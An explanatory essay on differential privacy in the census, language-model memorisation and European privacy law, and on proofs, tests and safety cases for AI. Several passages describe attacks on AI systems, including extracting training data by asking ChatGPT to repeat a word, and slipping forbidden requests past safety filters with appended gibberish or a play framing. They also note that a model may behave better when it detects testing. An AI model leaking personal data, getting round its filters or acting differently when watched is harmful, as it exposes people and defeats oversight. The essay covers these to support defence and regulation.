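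Christopher Kenny and colleagues at Harvard tested the April trial data in 2021. They found that it tended to undercount precincts with a mix of races or parties, which could distort the districts that mapmakers build from them. *Census TopDown*, which relied mainly on reconstructed 2010 data for Texas, however, found that mapmakers could still draw districts of acceptably equal size and detect racially polarised voting, although it calls the algorithm's overall privacy guarantees "poorly understood". A Bureau study later found the final settings fit for redistricting. The larger epsilon had partly addressed the Harvard team's complaint, but it weakened the privacy guarantee.

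Alabama sued in March 2021, before the Bureau had published the data. In *Alabama v. Department of Commerce*, it argued that deliberately altered counts were not the population figures the statute entitled it to. In June a three-judge federal court dismissed its claims against differential privacy, ruling that any harm from data that did not yet exist was speculative. Alabama later dropped the case.

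A group of Florida Republicans did not sue until September 2025. They argued in their *Plaintiffs motion for summary judgment* (2025) that differential privacy was an illegal sampling method and that, together with the Bureau's estimates for people in places such as dormitories, it had deprived Florida of two House seats. Differential privacy cannot have changed Florida's number of seats, because the Bureau added no noise to the state totals. According to the case record, *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, a court dismissed the case in February 2026 because it was filed too late, and dismissed a new version in July because the plaintiffs lacked standing.

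The plaintiffs have appealed to the Supreme Court, but University of South Florida College Republicans' *Jurisdictional Statement* (2026) focuses on the estimates for uncounted people. It quotes a dissenting judge who saw "a legal and temporal trap" in the ruling. Plaintiffs who sue before the census figures appear cannot yet show an injury, while those who wait for the figures may miss the deadline. Alabama faced the first obstacle and the Florida group the second, and neither got a ruling on whether the noise was lawful.

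### The ban on noise

The Bureau had planned to use differential privacy again in 2030, but its parent department, the Department of Commerce, forbade it on 4 June 2026. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) prohibits "noise infusion" in every statistical product the Bureau issues. The department prefers coarsening, which means rounding figures or combining groups and areas, and allows the Bureau to withhold figures only as a last resort. The ban also covers swapping, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), so the Bureau cannot return to its 2010 method. The ban does not change the published 2020 data.

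The Bureau says that noise had raised concerns about the accuracy and trustworthiness of its statistics. In *An American privacy emergency*, a post that other leading researchers also signed, Dwork (2026) attributes the order to politics. She quotes a complaint from the Center for Renewing America, which the White House budget director founded, that differential privacy makes it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asks about citizenship. Dwork points out that section 9 requires the Bureau to conceal the status of individuals.

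Coarsening has no guarantee comparable to the inequality, and Dwork uses a county with four businesses to show how it can fail. Each of two towns has a brewery and a bottling company. The first town's brewery and the second town's bottler are publicly owned. Suppose the Bureau publishes only combined staff numbers: 25 for the first town, 20 for the second, 32 for the breweries and 28 for the publicly owned businesses. The county total is 45, so the other two businesses employ 45 − 28, or 17. Adding the first town's 25 to the breweries' 32 gives 57, which counts the first town's brewery twice and those other two businesses once each. So that brewery has (57 − 17)/2, or 20, employees, although every published figure combined two businesses. The attack on the 2010 tables worked in the same way on a much larger scale.

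The Bureau can prevent this by publishing fewer and broader totals, but mapmakers then lose detail. In NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), Abowd said that the Bureau would have to redesign the 2030 redistricting data completely and that most political mapmakers would probably find the result unusable. Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) reported that Bureau leaders said in August that they were not discontinuing any products. They also conceded that the ban would make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). Both statements can be true, since the Bureau can keep a product but publish fewer tables in it.

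The order does not override section 9, and the Bureau must review the law that applies to each product before publishing it. The Bureau plans to release trial data for 2030 in mid-2027. The administration has proposed leaving noncitizens without green cards out of the census and dropping the questions on race and ethnicity, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*. Under that proposal, the Bureau would no longer have to protect answers about race and ethnicity, but it would need information on immigration status, which many people have stronger reasons to keep private.

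### How a guarantee can fail

A proof about a method does not guarantee that a program implements it correctly. In 2012 the computer scientist Ilya Mironov found a flaw in all four general-purpose differential privacy systems then publicly available. The proof for Laplace noise assumes that the noise can take any value, but a computer stores only some of the numbers between 0 and 1, so a program might be able to output a certain figure if the true count is 12 but not if it is 13. Anyone who sees that figure can rule out 13, which no finite epsilon allows. Bloch's search program failed for a similar reason, because its proof also assumed ideal numbers. The census system avoids this particular problem by drawing whole-number noise from a discrete version of the bell curve, and the Bureau published its code so that outsiders could check it.

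A correct program can still have weak settings. Apple began using differential privacy in 2016 to learn, for example, which emojis people type. Each device adds noise to the data before sending it to Apple. Apple did not publish its epsilon, but Jun Tang and colleagues worked it out by studying the software on Mac computers in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017). The epsilon for each piece of data was 1 or 2, which gives fairly strong privacy. But a device could send many pieces, and the total across four uses could reach 16 a day. Because the allowance renewed daily, the total could reach 480 in a month, which is too high to limit privacy loss in practice.

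Apple disputed this way of adding up the losses, partly on the grounds that it did not link different kinds of data to the same user. Keeping the data unlinked may well reduce the real risk, but the mathematical guarantee does not cover it, so users have to rely on Apple's promise. A customer who read only that Apple used differential privacy could not have known any of this.

NIST, the US standards agency, published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226) in March 2025 for people who have to assess such claims. It recommends starting with epsilon and the unit of protection, since a promise about each message or journey is much weaker than one about everything a person does. Assessors should find out which version of the definition the developer used, because the same epsilon can mean different things in different versions. They should also check whether the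 results are accurate enough to use and whether the noise distorts figures for small groups more than for large ones.

NIST does not set a maximum epsilon, so an evaluator can verify that a system's epsilon is 17.14 but cannot tell from the guidelines whether that is low enough. NIST also advises checking the code for faults like the one Mironov found and for running times that reveal something about the data. Evaluators should look at who can access the original records and how the organisation secures them, because the guarantee covers only what the organisation releases. An intruder who copies the confidential file gets the data without any noise.

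## Language models trained on personal data

A company that trains a language model releases either the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, or a service that uses them to answer questions. Either is much harder to inspect than a census table. Developers collect much of the training text from the web, so it usually includes personal data. European privacy regulators therefore have to decide whether a finished model still contains that data and whether its developer did enough to keep it out.

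### How models memorise and how testers find out

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training program shows it a passage, compares its prediction with the real next token, and adjusts the parameters to make the right token slightly more likely. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments capture grammar and general facts, and they can also capture a single passage word for word. If dozens of web pages give a dentist's name followed by her phone number, the digits can't be predicted from the rules of language, so the program can reduce the model's error on them only by storing them in the parameters.

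A language model can reproduce text that appeared in only one training document, though repetition makes this more likely. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some had each appeared in only one document.

The usual extraction test is to give a model the start of a training passage and check whether it produces the rest. In the technical report *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) tested Google's models with 100-token passages. They entered the first 50 tokens and counted a passage as exactly memorised if the model's next 50 all matched, or approximately memorised if they were within 10 per cent of the original. A match is weak evidence of memorisation if the text is predictable, since a model can continue "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday"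 without having stored any particular page.

Membership inference tests whether the developer trained the model on a given passage. The answer can itself be sensitive, for example if all the training records came from an HIV clinic. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to the passage and guesses that the passage was in the training data if that probability is unusually high. Deciding what counts as unusually high is difficult, because a model trained on fifty similar news reports may easily predict another that was not in its training data. Michael Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that such tests barely beat random guessing in most of the settings they tried. Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in the same year that a tester usually cannot determine how often the test gives a false alarm, because that would require an otherwise identical model trained without the passage.

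Planted strings avoid this problem. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 random ten-digit numbers and puts only one into the training text. If the finished model assigns that number a higher probability than any of the others, the odds of that happening by chance are one in 1,000. But an outsider cannot add a string to the training text of a model that has already been trained, so a regulator would have to require the test before training.

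### When a model counts as anonymous

In September 2024 Ireland's DPC asked the European Data Protection Board when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. Developers have a lot to gain from that label, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Even a company that trained a model unlawfully could keep running it outside the GDPR after making it anonymous.

The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) rejected the argument that parameters are never personal data because they are only numbers. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood is "insignificant" both that someone extracts their personal data directly from the parameters and that it comes out in answers, whether or not the user was looking for it. Authorities must consider all the means that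 the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. Some models automatically fail this test, such as one that a developer has tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

The Board took the word "insignificant" from the EU's Court of Justice, which held in 2016 that people are not identifiable if identifying them would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. The Board does not ask for proof because this legal test depends on what resources attackers have, what else they know and who can reach the model, and no theorem about a training program covers those facts. It therefore lets authorities demand less testing for a model that only a company's employees can use than for one that anybody can download.

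The Board does not say how small a likelihood must be to count as insignificant, and its "every person" condition is hard to meet with a test that measures an average. Sinha and colleagues tested about a million passages on VaultGemma, a Google model, and found none memorised. The training data held 13 trillion tokens, enough for 130 billion such passages. If the million were a random sample, the true rate could still be up to three in a million at 95 per cent confidence, or about 390,000 memorised passages.

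An authority should look at how the developer chose its sources, what personal data it filtered out before training and whether it used methods such as differential privacy. It should also consider attacks on the finished model, including extraction, membership inference and attempts to reconstruct training records. The developer's file should ideally show which attackers it considered, who ran each test, how and when, and what they found. The presence or absence of any one of these items is not conclusive.

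The EDPB warns that passing a test against known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". In 2023, for example, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and began printing training text, including people's contact details. It rarely did this in ordinary conversation, so a developer that had tested only ordinary conversation would have missed the leak.

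If an authority cannot confirm from the file that the measures worked, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, as the Bulgarian tax agency did. The opinion is of little help with Article 25 itself, because the Board calls data protection by design "an essential safeguard" that authorities should assess but says that it does not analyse the provision.

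*Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) applies the test to its own method, which adapts a language model to sensitive text without memorising details that identify people. The paper concludes that the adapted model is not anonymous under the opinion, because the researchers had no control over the data in the model they started from. Most businesses that adapt someone else's model would face the same problem.

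### Singling out as a mathematical test

The GDPR mentions "singling out" as one way to identify a person, but does not define it. Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, gave a definition that methods can be tested against. In their definition, an attacker sees what an organisation publishes about a set of records and then writes a description. If it fits exactly one record in the original data, it isolates the person in that record.

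Isolation alone cannot count as a failure, because an attacker can achieve it by guessing. Suppose the data covers 365 random people. The description "born on 15 March" fits exactly one of them about 37 per cent of the time, even if the organisation has published nothing. In general, if a description fits a share w of the population and there are n records, a blind guess isolates someone with probability

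n × w × (1 − w)^(n − 1)

The chance that a blind guess isolates exactly one person is close to zero when the description is very narrow, such as a vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch and was born on 15 March. An attacker who regularly isolates people with descriptions that narrow must have learned something from what was published. Cohen and Nissim call a method secure if no attacker can do significantly better than a blind guess.

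They then tested k-anonymity, a common technique in which an organisation blurs its records until each one matches at least k − 1 others. Suppose a hospital publishes 1,000 records this way with k set at 10. One group of ten patients shares an age range, a district, a diagnosis and a dozen other details. Because the software chose ranges that fit the data closely, the combination might match only one person in ten million outside the hospital. The attacker adds a condition that holds for a tenth of people, such as a birthday within a certain 36 days. The full description then isolates one of the ten patients with probability 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9, or 39 per cent. That description matches one person in a hundred million, so a blind guess that specific would have isolated one of the 1,000 patients only about 0.001 per cent of the time.

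Differential privacy can prevent this. If the hospital replaced one patient's record with a stranger's before running its program, the attacker's description would not depend on that patient and would fit her only by chance, with probability w. Under differential privacy, putting her real record back can raise that probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so the chance of isolating any of the n patients is at most n × e^ε × w. If ε is 1, the hospital's patients face a chance of at most about 0.003 per cent, compared with 39 per cent under k-anonymity. But at the census figure of 17.14, the formula gives more than 100 per cent, so it doesn't limit the risk.

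In 2014 the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out, and that differential privacy "may not" leave such a risk. Cohen and Nissim urged regulators to revisit these conclusions and said they knew of no mathematical analysis behind them. The Board's Opinion 28/2024 still refers authorities to the 2014 document for the anonymisation criteria. The Board was planning new guidelines on anonymisation at the time, and *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) calls for technical validation of the re-identification tests under those guidelines.

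Cohen and Nissim present their definition as necessary but not sufficient for anonymity. It assumes that each record is an independent random draw and that the attacker knows nothing about the particular people in the data. Two publications can also meet the definition separately but fail it together, for instance if one reveals an encryption key and the other a record encrypted with it.

*Anonymization*, a review of the field, raises the broader objection that European law treats anonymity as a property of data in a particular context, while differential privacy is a property of the method that produced the data. A weak method might do no harm if the data stays inside a locked research room. This is a good reason not to require differential privacy everywhere, but it doesn't justify a developer's claim that k-anonymity makes data safe to publish.

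### VaultGemma and the unit of protection

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. It has one billion parameters, which is small for a language model.

Ordinary training computes how each passage in a batch would change the parameters and applies the average change. Google's program first capped how much any one passage could change them, then added random noise about 0.6 times as large as that cap. The amount of noise does not grow with the batch, so it affects the average less in larger batches. Google used batches of about 518,000 passages and repeated the step 100,000 times.

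The resulting epsilon is at most 2, far below the census figure. A second parameter, delta, is about one in nine billion and roughly allows for rare cases in which the limit fails. The guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or perhaps 750 words. Google's announcement *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) explains that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact". If many sequences contain it, the model can generally supply it. Sinha and McKenna concede that protecting each user would be better where a developer can tell which data belongs to whom.

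A privacy regulator would care that the guarantee applies to each sequence rather than each person, because the GDPR protects people and one person may appear in thousands of sequences. One copy of a sequence can change the odds of any output by a factor of about 7, but epsilons add up across copies, so five copies can change the odds by a factor of about 22,000. Google sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate unit.

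In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma for memorisation where its guarantee is weakest, using about 14,500 unpredictable passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model that Google trained on the same data mixture without differential privacy. With five attempts at each passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8 per cent.

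These results are consistent with the guarantee and with Google's finding of no memorisation, since Google sampled passages from across its training data and most of those were probably rare. But they show that the measured rate can be zero or 7.6 per cent depending on which passages are tested. Diwan and colleagues also sent 200 prompts asking for the contact details of people with common names, and two of the answers matched real people. They could not tell whether those details came from the training data, which Google has not published.

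Privacy also made the model worse. The table gives scores, in per cent, on three standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

Gemma 3, Google's ordinary model of the same size, also uses newer training methods, so private training may not account for the whole gap. Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

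A year after VaultGemma's release, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, still used it as their example of a model privately trained from scratch. They found that it made more factual errors than Google's ordinary models. They also trained an older model, GPT-J, further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with and without differential privacy. Before this training, 32.9 per cent of the claims it generated for articles about recent AI products were correct. The figure was 37.7 per cent after ordinary training, 33.8 per cent after private training at an epsilon of 16, and 31.6 per cent at the stricter epsilon of 8, where the model had apparently learned nothing about these products. Accuracy is also one of the GDPR's principles, so a developer who adds noise to protect the people in the training data may breach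 that principle if the model then generates false claims about them.

### What an inspector could check

An inspector examining a model trained without differential privacy has only the developer's file and whatever attacks she can run. Extraction tests are useful because she can run them on a finished model without the developer's help. If the model completes a private phone number from the training data, that is strong evidence against a claim of anonymity. Failure to extract anything is much weaker evidence that the model is anonymous, as the ChatGPT attack showed.

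VaultGemma's guarantee gives an inspector more to check. She can read the training code, take the noise level, batch size and number of steps from the logs, and recalculate epsilon. She cannot tell from the model's parameters alone how much noise the developer added, so she depends on honest records, but planted strings offer a partial check. Suppose the developer writes 20,000 random strings, each the length of one sequence, and puts a random half of them into the training data. A tester sets a membership test so that it wrongly flags 10 of the 10,000 strings left out. With an epsilon of 2, the test should on average flag at most about 7.4 times as many of the included strings, or 74. If it flags 500, the training code or the epsilon calculation almost certainly contains an error.

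The formal route is therefore easier to check, but it establishes less than the law requires. An inspector who confirms an epsilon of 2 per sequence knows that no single sequence had much influence on the model. She still has to find out how many sequences mention the same person and decide whether the remaining likelihood is insignificant.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

No regulator is known to have carried out such an inspection, and the best-known European case against a model developer depended on much simpler evidence.

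Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy on 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch. In April it agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. The ban changed the service within weeks, long before any fine. By the end of April, OpenAI reported that it had published a notice about training, created forms for people to object to the use of their data, and added an age gate that asked for a date of birth. Children could enter a false date, so the Garante also required a plan for proper age checks.

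The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), announced that December, fined OpenAI €15 million. The breaches included one of Article 25(1), but only because ChatGPT had launched without age checks. OpenAI's terms required users aged 13 to 17 to have a parent's permission, but the company had no way to identify them. OpenAI replied that Europe had no agreed standard for verifying age, which the Garante did not accept as a reason to have no checks at all.

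OpenAI also said that before training on conversations, it separated them from users' accounts, filtered out personal identifiers and had people review the results. The Garante did not decide whether these design measures satisfied Article 25, although it treated OpenAI's efforts to limit personal data in training as a reason for a lower fine. Its findings show no sign of an extraction test.

The breach that did concern training was about when OpenAI documented its legal basis. The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis before it processes personal data. OpenAI relied on its "legitimate interest" in training the model, but its first draft assessments dated from 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. The Garante concluded that OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal basis in time. A memo from November 2022 might have met that objection without any change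 to the model. The Garante left the Irish DPC to decide the harder question of whether legitimate interest can justify such training, and to handle a complaint that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people.

The Garante imposed a combined fine of €9 million for lacking age checks, identifying a legal basis late and informing the public poorly, so the share for Article 25 is unknown. It added €5.68 million for failing to run a public information campaign as ordered, and €320,000 for failing to notify it of a data leak.

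The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the wrong authority had made it. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, which the DPC formally recognised as its European base on 15 February 2024. The judge held that, from that date, any pending case had to go to Ireland. The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that were over by then, but the judge found no legal basis for treating those breaches differently. She did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal, including the one on Article 25. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stressed that the court never considered whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

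The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) called this the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe, but the Garante had also fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in April 2025. That case again concerned the legal basis and age checks, and the Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained its model.

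Two decisions in May 2025 dealt more directly with training. Both concerned Meta's plan to train its models on public posts by adult users in Europe. The DPC let the plan go ahead after Meta made it easier to object and added safeguards such as removing identifiers from the data. It also asked Meta to report later on how well the safeguards worked. Two days after the DPC's statement, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request for an urgent injunction. The judges gave weight to the removal of names and email addresses and to users' right to object. Meta had not yet begun the training, so neither decision could draw on tests of the trained model.

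## Which safety properties of an AI model can be proved or measured

An inspector can recalculate VaultGemma's epsilon from its training logs, but nobody can calculate such a figure for the safety of a whole model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes that developers build AI systems that come with a mathematical limit on how likely they are to cause harm. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field.

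### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

The proposal combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that proves the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or at least calculates an upper limit on the chance that it will not.

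One of the paper's near-term examples is a DNA synthesiser (a machine that makes DNA to order) that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification might forbid any strand containing 50 consecutive letters from a list of dangerous genomes. The world model would describe how the machine turns an order into a strand, including how often it inserts a wrong letter. The verifier would have to prove that no order produces a forbidden strand.

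Under this approach, developers would have to supply the proof for any AI system above some level of risk. Finding a proof is hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, so the regulator would not need to understand the AI system. The regulator's staff could concentrate on whether the specification and the world model were right. Lawmakers could also set the standard as a number, such as a maximum yearly frequency of accidents of a given size, and the regulator could find a breach before any accident happened.

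Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison makes their proposal look a little stronger than it is, because engineers have equations for the load on a beam, but no one has equations for the effect of a conversation with an AI.

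### Why harm is hard to specify

The paper itself raises the problem of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer could specify something easier to measure, such as never naming a chemical on a list of poisons. But a model trained hard to meet that specification might learn to give recipes for poisons using household names for the ingredients.

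Dalrymple and colleagues reply that many systems have narrower jobs, and that a whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can define exactly what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car does not hit anyone" is a workable specification for the car. They also expect AI to help draft specifications and find gaps in them, and they point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal definition of what the system should do. That last point is fair, but a proof depends more heavily on the definition than training does. A developer who trains a model with a rough definition can look at the results and correct them, but a proof does not cover anything the specification leaves out.

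Critics also object that the proof covers only the world model. A customer could order two harmless pieces of DNA and join them at home to make a pathogen. If the world model includes nothing beyond the machine's output tray, the proof would still be valid.

A world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 at each step. A system proved safe under the model for 1,000 steps is then safe in reality with a probability of at least 0.9999^1000, or about 90 per cent. Over 10,000 steps, this minimum falls to about 37 per cent. The calculation is sound, but it requires knowing the model's error rate, and nobody knows that rate for a model of human behaviour.

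They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument is stronger for an AI system that plots against its developers than for the chatbot with the poison recipe, because the murderer does the planning in that case.

To account for human behavior without having to predict it, the paper suggests listing everything a person might do and requiring the specification to hold in every case. But someone who asks a chatbot about toxins might be planning a murder, so the chatbot could meet the specification only by refusing everyone who asks, including chemistry students.

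Work since then has not removed these difficulties. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is a research agenda, although it cites results for some of the components. It proposes that AI systems learn world models that engineers can analyse formally, with a measured error between the model and the environment. Yu (2026) reviewed 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concluded that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because an error in memory, planning or execution can still lead to a dangerous decision.

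### What engineers can prove about a neural network

Engineers can already prove that a classifier's answer will not change if someone alters the input slightly. This matters because changes too small for a person to see can make an ordinary classifier mistake an image of a stop sign for something else. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard proof for a method called randomised smoothing.

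The program makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to every colour value in each copy. It classifies all the copies and returns the most common label. Let σ (sigma) be the typical size of the noise, and suppose a share p of the copies get the label "stop sign". Now an attacker alters the original image. Let d be the size of the alteration, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. If d is small compared with σ, the noisy copies of the altered image look much like the noisy copies of the original, so most of them must get the same label. The share that still get "stop sign" is at least

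Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a random number from a standard bell curve is below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. "Stop sign" keeps its majority while this share is above one half, so the label cannot change as long as

d < σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. If colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and 90 per cent of the copies get the label "stop sign", the radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 0.64. If 99 per cent get that label, the radius is 1.16. The proof covers every alteration within the radius, including attacks nobody has thought of, and it works for a network of any size because it uses only the network's outputs. The tester has to estimate p from a sample, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong, which was at most 0.1 per cent in the 2019 experiments.

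The radius is small in practice. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so an alteration of 0.64 spread evenly over them changes each by less than half a step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. A sticker that covers 10 by 10 pixels and changes each colour value by half its range has a size of 8.7, far beyond the certified radius. Even at a radius of 0.5, the 2019 method certified the correct label for only 49 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 per cent in 2022.

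Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved a similar property for chatbots in 2023. Attackers had found they could get a forbidden request past a safety filter by adding gibberish to the end. Their defence runs the filter on the whole prompt, then repeats the check with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to a limit such as twenty. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the filter flags the original request on its own, and the attacker has added at most twenty tokens, one of the versions checked is that request, so the filter must catch it.

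That proof is complete, and a regulator could test an implementation of it in an afternoon. But it does not show whether the filter would recognise a request for the poison recipe as a scene in a play, because the user has written a new request instead of adding gibberish to the old one. Both methods deal with attacks that engineers can define by size, and a change of meaning has no such measure.

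### Proofs about the software around a model

A chatbot also depends on ordinary programs that check passwords, keep logs, run the filter and stop the model from reaching other computers. Engineers can state precisely what these programs should do. They could, for example, prove that no answer reaches a user before the filter has approved it.

Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software. Experts took years to verify the core of the seL4 operating system, which has only about 8,700 lines of code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries.

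The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to a Russian technology news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted these tests into specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input up to 64 megabytes would make the program crash with a memory error. In the process, it found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

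The proofs run to about 180 million lines, which no one will read. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that this need not matter, because a small, separately verified program checks every step. If the AI produces an invalid step, the checker rejects the proof and the AI has to try again.

The proofs don't cover faults caused by running several threads at once, linking to other libraries while the program runs, or hardware malfunctions. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that they also rely on mathematical descriptions of the processor and of Linux. Keles wants engineers to name the property they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". A regulator should want the same, because a library that never crashes can still calculate the wrong answer.

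The bigger danger is that AI writes the specification as well as the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which researchers asked an AI model to formalise the false claim that if 3^x is 5, then 3^(x+2) is 51 (the right answer is 45). The model added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number makes 3^x equal 5, so the statement never applies, and a proof checker will accept it as true. In another study the paper cites, 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's formal statements passed the computer's checks, but only 60.5 per cent meant what they were supposed to mean. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in making this point, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Anthropic's project ran less of this risk because it derived its specifications from existing tests.

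### What a clean test record proves

When nobody can specify a property formally, a developer can still measure how often the model fails. Suppose testers send a chatbot 3,000 independent requests for dangerous instructions and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3000. This probability falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent, so the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. After n tests without a failure, the upper limit at the same confidence level is about 3/n.

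If people make a billion such requests, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent allows a million failures. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion requests, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a self-driving car with a million safe miles "probably" fails less than once per million miles. That is too optimistic by this measure, because a car that fails on average once per million miles still has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without a failure. The developer would need about three million failure-free miles for 95 per cent confidence.

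The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the testers wrote 30 prompts and produced 100 slight variations of each, they may have little more than 30 separate tests, and the limit rises to almost 10 per cent. A developer who finds a failure and trains the model to avoid it needs new tests, because repeating the same 3,000 would reveal even less now that the model has been trained to pass them.

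Above all, the limit applies only if real use resembles the tests. Self-driving cars could become less safe if other drivers learn that the cars always give way and start cutting in front of them. Chatbot users deliberately look for weaknesses, and once somebody finds a trick that works, thousands of others can copy it. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI and outside testers had spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its precautions within a day of release. A model might also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested, in which case even a perfect record is weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

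A regulator could require tests to use new prompts written by people the developer did not choose, and could publish the test method in advance. This would produce a figure that two laboratories could compare, but only for the kinds of request they tested.

### How a safety case combines the evidence

Aircraft manufacturers have the same problem. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of a passenger aircraft's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. A hundred aircraft flying nonstop would need more than 1,100 years to reach a billion hours, so manufacturers can't show this with test flights alone. Instead, they calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If two hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both should fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours.

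The failure rates of redundant safeguards can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently. In 1989, fragments from a single exploding engine disabled all three hydraulic systems of a United Airlines DC-10. Similarly, a chatbot developer who runs two filters, each of which misses one bad answer in a thousand, cannot assume that together they miss only one in a million, because filters trained on similar data may miss the same answers.

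A safety case sets out such an argument in full so that others can challenge it. It starts from a claim, such as "this chatbot does not give poisoners significant help", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support: the model refuses direct requests, the filter catches most of the rest, and staff notice and fix any gap within a day. The evidence can be a proof for one claim and a test result for another. Operators of British nuclear plants must produce safety cases, which the regulator assesses.

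A safety case can also turn into checklist compliance. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all fourteen people on board died. The manufacturer had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over thirty years.

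OpenAI has begun to adopt the method. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an aspiration and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

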